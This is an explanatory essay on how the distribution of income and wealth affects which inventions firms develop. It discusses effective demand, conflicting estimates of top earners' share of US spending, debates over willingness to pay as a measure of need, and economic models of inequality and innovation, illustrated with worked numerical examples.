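# Economic inequality and which technologies get built

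## What it means for demand to be set by money

Economic inequality may affect both how much a society invents and what it invents. Firms develop products they expect to sell, and people can buy only what they can afford, so an unequal distribution of income and wealth could change which technologies exist and whom they serve.

The distinction behind this idea is an old one. Adam Smith, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), observed that a very poor man might in some sense have a demand for "a coach and six", meaning a carriage with a team of six horses. He would like one. But nobody will bring a coach to market for him, because he cannot cover the rent, wages and profit that go into supplying it. Smith kept the term "effectual demand" for the wants of people who can pay that much. The modern form is effective demand: wants backed by the money to pay for them. (John Maynard Keynes later used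 the same two words for total spending in an economy, which is a different idea.)

A related term is willingness to pay, the most money a person would give for something. It depends on the person's income as well as on how much they want it, and people disagree about whether it measures need fairly.

### Why the point matters more for inventions

A coach is an ordinary good, and most of its cost recurs with each one made. If Smith's poor man came into money, he could order one regardless of what his neighbours earned. A baker will likewise sell a loaf to anyone who can cover the cost of the flour, oven and labour.

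Much of the cost of an invention comes before the first sale. Research is a fixed cost, which the firm pays once, however many units it later sells, and has to recover from expected sales. For a new pill to be developed, there must be enough patients, with enough money between them, to pay for the research as well as the ingredients. Otherwise, even a patient who could afford the ingredients cannot buy the pill, because it does not exist.

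Two hypothetical drugs each cost $500 million to develop and almost nothing to make. One would sell to 1 million patients at $2,000 each, for $2 billion in revenue. The other would sell to 100 million patients at $4 each, the most they can afford, for $400 million. A firm would make $1.5 billion on the first drug and lose $100 million on the second, so no firm would develop the second, even though a hundred times as many people would take it.

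The research behind the $2,000 drug costs $500 per patient, while the research behind the $4 drug would cost $5 per patient. The $4 drug would be by far the cheaper way to treat a patient, but it doesn't get made because each patient can pay one dollar less than the research would cost.

The distribution of money matters as well as the total. Suppose a tax takes $200 from each of the million patients and gives $2 to each of the hundred million. Suppose also, generously, that the amount each person will pay for their drug changes by the full amount of the tax or transfer. The expensive drug would then bring in $1.8 billion and the cheap one $600 million, so firms would have reason to develop both, even though the total amount of money is unchanged. The same tax can also stop a drug from being developed. If the million patients could pay only $600 each, their drug would bring in $600 million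 before the tax but $400 million after it, and firms would drop it. The argument therefore predicts that a more equal distribution will lead to different inventions, but not necessarily more of them.

A market can be large because it has many buyers or because its buyers have a lot of money, as Nick Bunker pointed out in *How high levels of inequality might change what innovation we see* (2016), a commentary for the Washington research centre Equitable Growth. Economists call the gain from extra buyers the market-size effect and the gain from charging some buyers more the price effect.

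The example leaves out several factors. Drug candidates often fail, so a firm has to discount the potential revenue for the risk of failure. Governments, insurers and charities buy on behalf of people who could not pay for themselves. Some products that would cover their costs still go undeveloped, because the scientists who could develop them are scarce and another project pays better. And once a drug's patent has expired, competition can bring the price down to near the cost of making it. This narrows the argument considerably, because a poor patient who has the same illness as many rich ones may eventually benefit from research the rich patients paid for. The people with the most to lose are those whose needs richer buyers do not share.

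### How much of the spending comes from the top

Income is what a household receives over a period, including wages, profits, interest and benefits. Wealth is what it owns at a given moment, minus what it owes. Income inequality and wealth inequality describe how unevenly each is spread across households, and one can be much larger than the other. Hoham and Yang estimated both for the United States in a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis, *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*. The top fifth of earners received 60% of total earnings on average between 2020 and mid-2025 and owned 71% of the wealth, up from 54% and 61% in the 1990s.

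The rate of innovation is how much a society invents overall, and its direction is which products and methods it invents. A country could double the number of patents it produces without changing the mix, or keep the number steady while its engineers move from tractors to video games. The argument about effective demand is mostly about direction.

For a firm deciding what to develop, the relevant figure is what people spend, rather than their income or wealth. Estimates of the share of US consumer spending that comes from the top tenth of earners differ by about a factor of two. Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm, put it at 45.8% in 2025, according to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' Consumer Expenditure Survey put it at 22.9% in 2024. Many people still repeat a higher Moody's number, 49.2%, which spread after Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners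 Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025). The 45.8% figure is lower because Moody's has since changed its method to reflect taxes.

The two estimates disagree because only one of them starts from purchases. In *Have U.S. consumers gone "K-shaped"?*, a review for the Minneapolis Fed, Horwich (2026) described how Moody's derives spending from income and saving. (A "K-shaped" economy is one in which the rich pull ahead while everyone else lags.) Moody's analysts estimate how much each income group saves by combining Federal Reserve data on what the group owns with data on the flow of money into financial assets. They then subtract that saving from the group's disposable income and count the rest as spending. Any error in the income or saving figures therefore carries over into the spending estimate. For example, if the analysts miss a billion dollars of saving by the rich, they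 overstate that group's spending by the same amount.

There is good reason to think the Moody's figure of 45.8% is too high. Antoine Levy, an economist at Berkeley, argued in Advisor Perspectives' account that most estimates put the top tenth's share of income after taxes and benefits between 30% and 37%. People with high incomes also save a larger fraction of their income, so their share of spending should be even lower. Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's, "wouldn't die on the hill" of the 45% figure, but would fight hard for the claim that the share has risen over the past 30 to 35 years.

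The official survey has the opposite weakness. Its staff interview about 20,000 households and collect spending diaries from about 11,000 more. In the survey, households in the top tenth spent an average of $179,513 in 2024, according to *Expenditures*, a series in the St Louis Fed's FRED database. But people forget some of their spending, such as gambling losses and media subscriptions, and the richest are the least willing to discuss their money. Horwich noted that the survey now picks up less than 60% of the consumer spending in the national accounts, partly because it leaves out what employers and governments spend on a household's behalf, especially on health care. Hoham and Yang tested how well the survey covers the rich. The top fifth of its sample has about 47% of all income, compared with 60% in the Fed's Survey of Consumer Finances, which seeks out wealthy households.

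Government statisticians have tried to correct the survey by fitting its results to the national accounts and adding the missing categories. In their prototype, the top tenth accounts for 25.7% of spending in 2023. The adjustment corrects for forgotten purchases and for health insurance that employers buy. It probably does little about rich households that never answered, because the split between income groups still comes largely from the same survey.

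Pringle (2026), in *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*, reported a newer Moody's estimate that the top fifth accounted for 60% of spending in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Averages in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026) imply a share of 38.9% for 2025, though a government shutdown stopped data collection for two months of that year.

| Estimate for the United States | Top tenth's share of spending | Top fifth's share of spending |
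|---|---|---|
| Moody's Analytics | 45.8% (2025) | about 60% (year to early 2026) |
| Hoham and Yang, Moody's method with taxes | no figure | 57% (average, 2020 to mid-2025) |
| Survey fitted to national accounts | 25.7% (2023) | no figure |
| Consumer Expenditure Survey | 22.9% (2024) | 38.9% (2025) |

Nobody knows the top tenth's true share of spending, but it should lie somewhere between 25% and 37% if Levy's ceiling is right and the survey does miss the rich. An average household in the top tenth would then spend about three to five times as much as an average household in the rest of the population, and a firm that counts dollars would give it proportionally more weight. Even the lowest estimate in the table implies a ratio of 2.7, and the Moody's figure implies 7.6. Richer buyers therefore count for more to such a firm on any of these estimates, though how much more is uncertain.

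The trend is less certain. Moody's estimates that the top fifth's share of spending rose from 50% before the internet bubble to 60% now. Hoham and Yang, using nearly the same method, found a rise of only four points since the 1990s, from 53% to 57%. In the repaired official series, the top tenth's share was nearly flat, at 26.3% in 2000 and slightly less in 2023. Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026) reported that Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm, has also argued that the wealthiest households' share has held at roughly 40% for 25 years. If the rich have had much the same share of spending since 2000, rising inequality is a weaker explanation for any further tilt of new products towards them over that period.

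All of these series also rank households by income, but households pay for purchases out of wealth too. People with large holdings can borrow against them, and households tend to spend more when their shares rise in value. Axios cited a New York Fed finding that the real net worth of the top 1% of earners has grown by more than 25% since 2023, compared with less than 10% for the middle 40% of households. A retired couple with a small income and a large portfolio may rank near the bottom by income but spend as much as people at the top.

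Total spending also differs from the market for any particular invention, since it includes everything households buy. Housing alone takes 33.9% of the average household's budget in the official survey. The top tenth may account for nearly all the sales of one product and hardly any of another.

### Four claims that can fail separately

"Inequality shapes technology" could mean at least four things: that buyers' money influences which products get made, that wages influence what gets automated, that owners and funders influence what gets researched, and that political spending influences the rules. Each has its own mechanism and could be true even if the others are false.

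The two-drug example illustrates the claim that firms put their research into goods for the groups with more to spend. This is hard to test because causation also runs the other way, since a good new product draws spending towards itself. Researchers therefore look for a natural experiment, an outside change such as a new law or an ageing population that lets them separate cause from coincidence. The claim would be weakened if a group's spending power jumped for an outside reason and firms, given enough years, developed no more products for that group than for similar ones. It would also be weakened if inventions mostly followed whatever science makes easy. Some illnesses have no drug because nobody understands the biology, and richer patients would not change that quickly.

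Wages also matter, because people sell their labour as well as buying goods. A firm considering a machine compares its cost with the pay it would save. A machine that costs $30,000 a year and replaces one worker saves money if the worker earns $40,000, but not if the worker earns $20,000. Where many people work for very little, firms should therefore have less reason to invent or install labour-saving machines. Such machines are process innovation, a cheaper way to make an existing good, whereas a new drug is product innovation. It would be evidence against this effect of wages if firms whose wage bills rose for an outside reason, such as a higher legal minimum or the sudden loss of migrant workers, then automated no faster than comparable firms. A correlation between high wages and many machines is weak evidence for it, because machines can also raise pay by making workers more productive.

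The claim about owners and funders depends on wealth more than on income. The top fifth of the income distribution owns almost 90% of US corporate shares and mutual funds, according to Fed figures that Pringle cited. Founders, large investors and donors can choose projects for reasons other than expected sales, such as curiosity, prestige or an illness in the family. Ownership figures alone are weak evidence for the claim, though, because someone with an index fund owns small stakes in hundreds of companies without directing their research. To support the claim, researchers would have to show that rich funders choose different projects than public agencies or profit-seeking firms would. If their choices match those of either group, their control of the money doesn't change the direction of research.

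Political spending can affect which technologies get built indirectly, through government policy. Governments decide patent terms, research subsidies, taxes, safety approvals and the budgets of public laboratories, all of which alter what is worth inventing. The claim that political spending shapes technology holds only if the money changes a rule and the rule then changes what people invent. It fails if firms that lobby get no better treatment than similar firms that do not, or if they win the rule they wanted and research continues as before. Lobbying records alone cannot establish either step, because a firm may spend heavily in support of a law that legislators were going to pass anyway.

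## Whether willingness to pay measures need

If firms direct their research to wherever buyers will pay the most, that is a problem only when what people will pay is a poor guide to what they need. Many economists think it is a fairly good guide, or at least better than any other. Most of the debate has been about ordinary goods, and not all of it applies to inventions.

### The case for letting buyers decide

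In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) pointed out that nobody has all the information needed to run an economy. Much of it is details that only people on the spot know, such as which machine is idle or which ship has an empty hold. The statistics a planner works from average those details away. Hayek used the example of tin becoming scarce because a mine closes or someone finds a valuable new use for the metal. The price of tin rises, so the firms that use it use less or switch to substitutes, and the makers of the substitutes adjust in turn. Hardly any of them know why tin became scarce, but they only need to know its price.

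Ludwig von Mises, in *Human Action*, argued that consumers ultimately control production, an idea economists call consumer sovereignty. Business owners direct production, but a firm that makes the wrong things loses money until it closes. Mises borrowed the comparison of the market to a democracy in which every penny is a ballot. He thought the market was better than an election in one way, because minorities also get what they vote for. Publishers print lyric poetry for a small readership as well as popular detective stories, and bakeries make special bread for the sick.

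Mises, who compared spending to voting, conceded that "the rich cast more votes than the poorer citizens", but replied that these extra votes come from an earlier round of voting. In a pure market economy, he argued, people become rich by serving consumers well and stay rich only by continuing to do so. This leaves out fortunes that people inherited or owe to political favours. It also addresses whether the rich deserve their money, rather than whether their needs are greater. Someone who made a billion dollars from useful water pumps may deserve all of it, but that doesn't mean they need headache treatment more than other people do.

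The comparison with voting works less well for inventions than for bread. Mises claimed that on the market "no vote is cast in vain", which is roughly true of poetry, because a small print run is cheap. It is false of the $4 drug described earlier, where the money of a hundred million patients had no effect because it did not cover the cost of the research. Mises also allowed one exception to the rule of the consumer, for monopoly pricing, and a patent is a temporary monopoly.

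Hayek's argument loses some of its force here too. Tin has a price, but a drug that nobody has developed does not, so a firm has to guess what people would pay for it. The firm may still guess better than a ministry would, since it loses its own money when it is wrong. (Hayek had a further defence of unequal spending, that the rich pay for early versions of what later become mass goods.)

### What a dollar is worth to different people

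Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to people the more money they have. They call this the declining marginal utility of income, where "utility" means welfare and "marginal" refers to one more unit. A common formula for this is logarithmic utility, in which a person's welfare is the logarithm of their income, so the welfare they get from an extra dollar is 1 divided by their income.

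People will pay for a product up to the point where losing the money would hurt them as much as the product helps. The welfare a product brings them is therefore roughly their willingness to pay multiplied by how much a dollar adds to their welfare.

Suppose someone with $1,000,000 a year would pay $500 for one product, and someone with $10,000 a year would pay $50 for another. Dividing each amount by annual income gives 0.0005 units of welfare for the first product (0.05% of income) and 0.005 for the second (0.5%). The second does ten times as much good, although a firm counting dollars would rank it far below the first. For the two products to do equal good, the richer person would have to be willing to pay $5,000.

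The factor of ten depends on the logarithmic formula. A more general formula values a dollar at 1 divided by income raised to some power, and the logarithmic formula uses a power of 1. With a power of 0.5 the two products would do equal good, and with a power of 2 the cheaper one would do a thousand times as much. Nobody can measure the right power directly, because there is no way to measure two people's welfare on the same scale. Willingness to pay understates the needs of the poor for any power above zero, but how far it understates them is partly a matter of judgement.

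In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget issued a new version of Circular A-4, its guidance on how federal agencies should weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. The new version, which was in effect only briefly, encouraged agencies to give more weight to dollars that went to poorer groups. Its formula divided the median income by the group's income and raised the result to a power. With a power of 1, a group with half the median income would get a weight of 2, and a group with twice the median would get a weight of 0.5.

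*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* criticized the weights for treating everyone as having the same utility function, and argued that applying them to property losses could be very inefficient. For instance, an agency might reject a flood barrier that would save rich homeowners more than it cost.

The Trump administration withdrew the circular, and the weights with it, in early 2025. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) dates the withdrawal to January, while *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* dates it to February. That April, the budget office's director also revoked the 2023 version of a companion circular on federal programmes and reinstated the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

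### Wealth maximisation and its critics

Without weights, an agency is left with the simpler Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the people who gain from it would pay more to have it than the people who lose would pay to avoid it. The winners could then compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but they don't have to. A stricter test requires a Pareto improvement, which is a change that leaves nobody worse off. Hardly any real policy passes that test, which is much of the reason economists turned to Kaldor-Hicks.

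In the 1970s Richard Posner, an American legal scholar who later became a federal judge, turned the test into a general principle for law and government, which he called wealth maximisation. "Wealth" here means the total people would be willing to pay for the way things are arranged, so it can grow without anyone's bank balance changing.

*Is Wealth a Value?* (Dworkin, 1980) gives the example of Derek, who is poor and loves a book he owns, but needs money so badly that he would sell it for $2. Amartya is rich and only mildly interested in the book, but would pay $3 for it. If the government takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without compensating Derek, wealth rises by $1. Dworkin thought it absurd to count this as an improvement, since Amartya gets the book because he is rich, even though it mattered more to Derek.

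Posner (1980) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Value of Wealth*, and stood by the principle. In a passage that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng quotes, Posner called it "an ethically attractive guide to social policy". Ng defends it more narrowly, arguing that courts can maximise wealth as a means to welfare, provided that the government redistributes income separately.

Dworkin's story shows that wealth and welfare can move in opposite directions, but it is an objection to taking things by force and applies much less to trade. If Amartya had bought the book for $2.50, both men would have been better off. A firm that develops a drug for rich patients is more like that seller, since its customers pay for the drug and nobody takes anything from the poor. The poor lose out less directly, when scientists who could have worked on their illnesses work on something else, or when a public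 agency uses willingness to pay to decide what research to fund.

Liscow, in *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018), examined public decisions such as where to build a park. A city can build one for $1 million in either a rich neighbourhood or a poor one. The rich residents would pay $2 million for it and the poor residents $500,000, though a park would improve both groups' lives equally. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, the city should build only in the rich neighbourhood, and the test does not require the rich residents to pay for the park.

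For some benefits, income makes no difference to willingness to pay. If a factory's smoke costs two identical laundromats a dollar of profit each, both owners would pay up to a dollar to stop it, whether they are rich or poor. But Liscow argued that richer people will pay more for most things a government provides, including clean air and safe roads, so a government that allocates them by willingness to pay will tend to give richer people more.

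Federal transport planning is Liscow's clearest case. The Department of Transportation has valued an hour saved on planes and high-speed trains more highly than one saved on other trips between cities, explicitly because the passengers have higher incomes. Applicants for some federal grants must use these values. Shaviro (2019), discussing a later paper by Liscow, gave illustrative figures of $63 for a rich traveller's hour and $25 for a poor traveller's. Other agencies avoid part of the problem by using one average figure for everybody, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it values a reduced risk of death.

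Choi (2023), in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, objected that a policy that serves the rich is hardly biased if the rich pay for it. He also argued that Liscow's definition is too broad, because even a law that protected everyone's property equally would count as favouring the rich, who have more of it. Choi's point about payment is a good one, and Liscow partly accepts it. Liscow agrees that there would be no problem if fares covered the government's spending on transport, but says they rarely do.

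Rich buyers largely pay for the research behind their own purchases, so private research that favors them is not a gift to them in the way the park is. Publicly funded research that favors them is much harder to defend, unless they also pay correspondingly more in tax.

### When prices find the people who need something most

Even if willingness to pay is a flawed measure of need, having the government give everyone the same amount might be worse. Among people with the same income, those who need something more will generally pay more for it, while equal rations ignore differences in need. In *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective...* (1977), Weitzman modeled when each method does better.

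The model has a fixed supply of some good. How much each person buys depends on the price, on their need, and on how much a dollar matters to them. Weitzman measured need by how much a person would buy compared with others on the same income. The ideal allocation is what everyone would buy if incomes were equal, and he scored each method by the average squared gap between what people get and that ideal. The advantage of prices over equal rations then comes to

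V(need) − B²p² × V(value of a dollar)

where V is the variance, a measure of how widely something is spread, p is the market price, and B is how strongly purchases respond to price. Prices do better when needs differ a lot, and rations do better when incomes do.

Take four groups of equal size and enough of the good for 10 units per person. People with high needs should get 13 units and people with low needs 7. Under mild inequality, a dollar matters three times as much to the poorer groups as to the richer ones. Under severe inequality it matters 19 times as much. (B times p is 4 in both cases.)

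| Group | Ideal | Equal rations | Prices, mild inequality | Prices, severe inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer, high need | 13 | 10 | 15 | 16.6 |
| Richer, low need | 7 | 10 | 9 | 10.6 |
| Poorer, high need | 13 | 10 | 11 | 9.4 |
| Poorer, low need | 7 | 10 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Average squared gap | 0 | 9 | 4 | 13 |

When inequality is mild, prices come closer than equal rations to distributing a good according to need. Poorer people with high needs get less than they should, but still more than richer people with low needs. Under severe inequality, the richer people with low needs get more, and equal rations come closer to the ideal.

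Weitzman also gave a version that relies only on what people buy. Prices do better than rations if the variance in purchases among people with the same income is more than half the variance across the whole population, but not if most of the variation comes from income. A 1996 extension, *Which allocation system is more effective in getting a commodity to those...*, added that a government must spend money to run a ration system and prevent resale, which makes rationing less attractive.

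Weitzman acknowledged that caring about who gets one particular good, whatever else people might prefer to have, violates consumer sovereignty. He defended it only for things that societies often treat as special, such as food, medical care and legal aid. He also ignored where the buyers' money goes, which he said "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". It usually is the most relevant consideration for inventions. The model could help a health service share out the first doses of a new vaccine, but it assumes that supply is fixed, which isn't true of inventions. A low price gets existing doses to more of the people who need them, but it also reduces the revenue that would pay for future research.

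### Redistributing income separately

The standard reply to this is to let markets decide what gets made and deal with inequality through taxes and benefits. Its theoretical basis is the second welfare theorem. An outcome is efficient, in Pareto's sense, if no change could help one person without hurting another. Many outcomes are efficient, some very equal and some very unequal. According to the theorem, competitive markets can reach any of them if the government first redistributes what people own. A society that wants a more equal outcome therefore doesn't have to interfere with prices.

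The theorem holds only under strong assumptions. No buyer or seller can be big enough to influence prices. There must be a market for everything people care about, and there must be no side effects on bystanders. Production must not involve large fixed costs. The government must redistribute with lump sums, meaning taxes and payments that stay the same whatever a person does.

The assumption about fixed costs does not hold for drug research, because no firm could recover what it spent if competition kept prices down to the cost of making each pill. Governments therefore grant patents, which let firms charge more, but even a patent may not let them recover that spending.

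Suppose a drug costs $500 million to develop and almost nothing to make. Fifty million patients would pay $8 for it and another fifty million would pay $4. Together they would pay $600 million, so the drug is worth developing by the Kaldor-Hicks test. But a firm would take in only $400 million whether it charged $8 and sold to half the patients or charged $4 and sold to all of them, so nobody develops the drug. The revenue a firm can collect is therefore an imperfect measure of willingness to pay, which is itself an imperfect measure of need. Redistributing income would not necessarily get the drug developed, because the same thing could happen if all the patients had equal incomes and those willing to pay $8 were simply more ill.

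Lump sums are also hard to set fairly, because a government would have to know how much each person is capable of earning, and people have good reason to hide it. Governments tax actual income instead, which gives people less reason to earn it. Redistribution then reduces total income as well as dividing it differently.

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell have a version of the standard reply that still holds despite this point. As Liscow explains it, they accept that taxes discourage work but argue that the alternatives do too. A rule that favours people with low incomes gives them less reason to earn more and also distorts whatever the rule governs, whereas an income tax only discourages work.

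The $63 and $25 hours illustrate their reasoning. If the government saves the poor traveller an hour, that traveller gains $25 and the rich one gains nothing. If it instead saves the rich traveller an hour, taxes them $40 and gives that money to the poor traveller, the rich one gains $23 and the poor one gains $40, so both prefer the second plan.

That works only if someone collects the $40. Weitzman wrote that in real policy such compensation is "practically never paid". Liscow similarly assumes that a policy's effects on rich and poor "stick" because legislatures don't adjust taxes to offset them, though he calls this an open empirical question. A more optimistic view, which goes back to Hicks, is that people who lose from one efficient policy will gain from the next. Liscow thinks this plausible for policies like the one on factory smoke, where income makes no difference, but it is much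 less plausible where every decision favors the same group.

Redistribution has an advantage that matters particularly for inventions, because it changes what firms find worth developing without requiring an official to choose the product. The $200 tax, for example, made the cheap drug profitable. Where taxes and benefits raise poor people's incomes, they deal with much of the problem at its source. But much of the world's inequality is between countries, and no tax authority covers both rich and poor countries. Where redistribution falls short, a government can try to influence prices or, more ambitiously, steer technology.

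In *Redistribution through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018) asked what a planner should do within one market when wider redistribution isn't possible. The planner knows roughly how needs and money are spread among buyers and sellers but can't observe any individual's, and nobody has to take part. Under these conditions the second welfare theorem fails, so helping the poorer side means giving up some efficiency.

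In their simplest example, buyers value a good at anywhere from $0 to $60, spread evenly. Sellers value it over the same range, but a dollar matters five times as much to them, so they would accept between $0 and $12. The market price is $10, and five-sixths of the buyers and sellers trade. A planner who could set only the price and wanted to maximize total welfare would choose $30. Only half of the buyers would still buy, and half of the sellers, picked at random, would get to sell. Total welfare would still rise by 62%, because much more money would reach people who badly need it. If a dollar mattered only twice as much to the sellers, the planner would keep the market price.

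Planners usually have more tools than a single price. In the published version, *Redistribution Through Markets* (2021), the best policy for inequality between buyers and sellers works like a tax. Buyers pay more than sellers receive, and the difference is split equally among the people on the poorer side. Price controls can be worthwhile when inequality within one side is high, if people's behaviour in the market reveals who is poor.

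That condition is hard to meet for the buyers of a new product. Someone who sells a kidney cheaply is probably short of money, but someone who buys an expensive drug probably isn't, and the poorest patients never enter the market. In the 2018 version, Dworczak and colleagues found that under fairly standard conditions a planner should not ration buyers, however unequal they are, and should instead give money to the poorer side of the market. Rationing buyers could make sense if such payments were impossible. The model covers trade in an existing good, so it leaves out how price controls affect research.

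### The difficulties of going by need

Replacing willingness to pay requires another measure of need. Health economists can count years of healthy life, but no similar unit covers a water pump, a phone and a video game. People also have reason to exaggerate their needs unless they must give something up, as they do when they pay a price. Hayek's point about local knowledge also applies, since a family knows things about its own circumstances that no official does.

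Interfluidity's *Price rationing* (2023) observed that little harm comes from letting only the wealthy afford designer handbags, whereas unequal access to food, water or housing can be disastrous. A society can therefore leave most goods to the market and still make exceptions, but someone has to choose them, and Weitzman admitted that the choice is often arbitrary.

Public allocation has its own failures. Econlib's *Who gains under non-price rationing?* argued that American states spent so long debating how to distribute Covid vaccines fairly that they slowed the whole rollout and caused deaths, while many of the first doses went to wealthier people anyway. It is an opinion piece and gives no estimate of how many people died because of the delay. But the delay it describes is a real problem that Weitzman's model leaves out, because rations in the model arrive as promptly as purchases.

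The $4 drug also illustrates a risk of paternalism. Suppose a charity has the $500 million that the research would cost. It could develop the drug and give it away, or it could give each of the hundred million patients $5. If the drug is really worth only $4 to each of them, they would all prefer the cash. When poor people will pay little for a product because money is so valuable to them, that is a reason to give them money, but not necessarily the product.

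The drug could still be the better gift. Getting $5 to each of a hundred million people may cost far more than $500 million. Patients may underestimate how well the drug works, or may be children whose parents decide for them. Treating one person may protect others from infection. And if more people keep falling ill, the drug can go on treating them at almost no extra cost, long after the first hundred million people have spent the cash.

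## Mathematical models of income distribution and invention

Redistribution gives poorer people more to spend, but it takes the money from richer people who might have paid for other inventions. Economists have built mathematical models to work out which effect is larger.

Most standard models of economic growth can't show how income distribution affects which technologies get invented, because they assume that everyone divides their spending in the same way. In these models, someone with ten times the income buys ten times as much bread and ten times as many cars, so moving $100 from one person to another leaves the demand for every product unchanged. But a 1984 study cited in *The Macroeconomics of Model T* (Foellmi, Wuergler and Zweimüller, 2013) found that the richest group of American households bought twice as many different goods as the poorest. Economists call preferences non-homothetic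 when richer people buy different things, not just more of the same things.

### Goods in order of priority

One simple model ranks goods by how urgently people want them. Each household buys one unit of each good in order, starting with the most urgent, until its money runs out.

Suppose ten households choose from a list of goods in the same order, and each good costs $100. Eight households have $200 and two have $700. The first two goods sell ten units each, and the next five sell two each. If the households shared the $3,000 total equally, each would buy three goods. Sales of the third good would rise from two to ten, and nobody would buy the fourth to the seventh. At given prices, the income distribution determines how many units of each good are sold.

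In *Income Distribution, Market Size, and Industrialization* (1989), the economists Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny used a ranking like this to explain why some poor countries industrialise and others don't. In their model, craft workers can already make every good at a constant cost per unit. A factory has a lower cost per unit but also a fixed cost. For example, a factory for the third good might have a fixed cost of $150 and save $30 a unit. It can't charge more than $100, because its customers would go back to the craft workers, so it earns $30 on each sale before the fixed cost. With only two customers it would earn $60, which is less than the fixed cost, so nobody would build it. Ten customers would bring in $300, enough to cover the fixed cost and leave a profit of $150.

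Their historical example was Colombia, where a tobacco boom in the mid-nineteenth century enriched a few plantation owners, who bought imported luxuries. A later coffee boom spread income among many small farmers, who bought simpler goods that local manufacturers could make.

The price in this model stays at $100 however rich the customers are, so inequality matters only by changing the number of buyers (the market-size effect). The fixed-price assumption fits a factory competing with craft workers, but it fits a patented invention less well because the inventor can charge more when some buyers are richer. Adding this price effect can reverse the model's result.

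### Twenty rich buyers and eighty poor ones

Suppose a firm has invented a product that costs $2 a unit to make, and must charge everyone the same price. Its market is 20 rich people who would each pay up to $30 and 80 poor people who would each pay up to $10. If it charges $10, it sells to all 100 and earns $8 on each, or $800 in total. If it charges $30, it sells only to the rich and earns $560, so it charges $10.

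Now suppose inequality rises, so that the rich would pay $50 and the poor $5. The total everyone would pay is still $1,400. Selling to all 100 people at $5 would earn only $300, while selling to just the rich at $50 earns $960. The firm stops selling to the poor, and its reward for the invention rises by a fifth. An invention that costs $900 to develop is now worth developing, though it wasn't before.

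By contrast, greater inequality reduces the reward for cheaper production. A process innovation that cuts the unit cost by $1 is worth $100 to a firm with 100 customers in a more equal society, but only $20 to a firm with 20 customers in a less equal one. If the research cost $50, only the firm in the more equal society would pay for it.

However, the one-fifth rise depends on the starting point. In the table, the total stays at $1,400 and only the split between the two groups changes.

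| Rich would pay | Poor would pay | Profit from serving everyone | Profit from serving the rich | Value of cutting unit cost by $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $14 | $14 | $1,200 | $240 | $100 |
| $30 | $10 | $800 | $560 | $100 |
| $40 | $7.50 | $550 | $760 | $20 |
| $50 | $5 | $300 | $960 | $20 |

The firm takes the larger of the two profits in each row. Its profit is highest when everyone would pay the same, falls as inequality grows, and starts to rise again once the firm stops selling to the poor. A firm facing moderate inequality would gain from either less or more inequality.

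An invention can also bring a larger reward while providing less benefit. If the rich would pay $30 and the poor $10, the product is worth $1,400 to its 100 users and costs $200 to make, a net gain of $1,200. The firm gets $800 of that, and the rich get the other $400 because they pay $10 for something worth $30 to them. At $50 and $5, the net gain is only $960, and the firm gets all of it. The firm's reward is a fifth higher than before, while the total benefit, even measured by willingness to pay, is a fifth lower.

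### When inequality speeds up growth

*Income Distribution and Demand-Induced Innovations* (Foellmi and Zweimüller, 2006) models a whole economy of firms like the one in the example, in which two classes of people buy goods in order from a ranked list. An inventor uses labour for research and gets a permanent monopoly on one new good. Each invention also adds to a common stock of knowledge that makes all workers more productive, so the rate of invention determines the rate of growth.

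In this economy, some firms must sell to everyone and others only to the rich. If every firm set a price the poor could afford, the rich would have money left over and would pay almost anything for one more good, so some firm would raise its price. If every firm sold only to the rich, the poor would have nothing to buy. The most urgent goods therefore sell to everyone, and the newest only to the rich. A new product starts as a luxury. Its maker raises the price as the rich grow richer, then cuts it sharply so that the poor can buy it too.

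When the gap between rich and poor widens, the rich will pay more for a product while it is new, but the poor will take longer to become customers and will pay less when they do. Foellmi and Zweimüller proved that, under their assumptions, the first effect, called the price effect, is always larger. The extra profit comes early and the lost profit comes late, and firms discount later profits. The delay in reaching the poor barely reduces profit, because at the moment a firm switches to the mass market, it earns the same whether it sells only to the rich or to everyone. In their model, more inequality therefore leads to more invention and faster growth.

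The labour market gives another way to see this. In the model, the economy's workers either make goods or do research:

1 = b × [βn + (1 − β)] + F × g

Here 1 is the whole workforce, β is the share of people who are poor, n is the fraction of existing goods they can afford, and g is the growth rate. The number b is the workforce needed to make every good for everyone, and F is the research labour needed per unit of growth. If β = 0.8, n = 0.5, b = 1.6 and F = 2, production uses 96% of workers, research uses 4%, and the economy grows at 2% a year.

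Suppose a transfer from the poor to the rich leaves the poor able to afford 49% of goods instead of 50%. The rich already own one of everything, so they buy no more than before and pay higher prices. Production then needs only 94.7% of workers, which leaves 5.3% for research, and growth rises to about 2.6%. In little more than three years, the poor catch up with where they would have been without the transfer, and they are better off from then on. Foellmi and Zweimüller showed that such a transfer can leave everyone better off if people are patient enough and the poor are not too poor, but that the very poor always lose.

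These numbers are illustrative, but the speed of the recovery shows how much the result depends on the assumption that the rich can spend extra money only on higher prices for new inventions, not on hiring a gardener or having a suit made by hand. The labour that used to serve the poor therefore moves into research rather than into serving the rich.

### When the rich have something else to buy

Foellmi and Zweimüller acknowledged that their result could fail if buyers had substitutes. In the example with 20 rich and 80 poor buyers, suppose an older product does the same job for $20, so the inventor can't charge more than that. If the rich would pay $30 and the poor $10, the cap makes no difference, and the firm still serves everyone and earns $800. If the rich would pay $50 and the poor $5, the firm sells only to the rich, at $20, and earns $360, so more inequality now cuts the reward for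 inventing by more than half.

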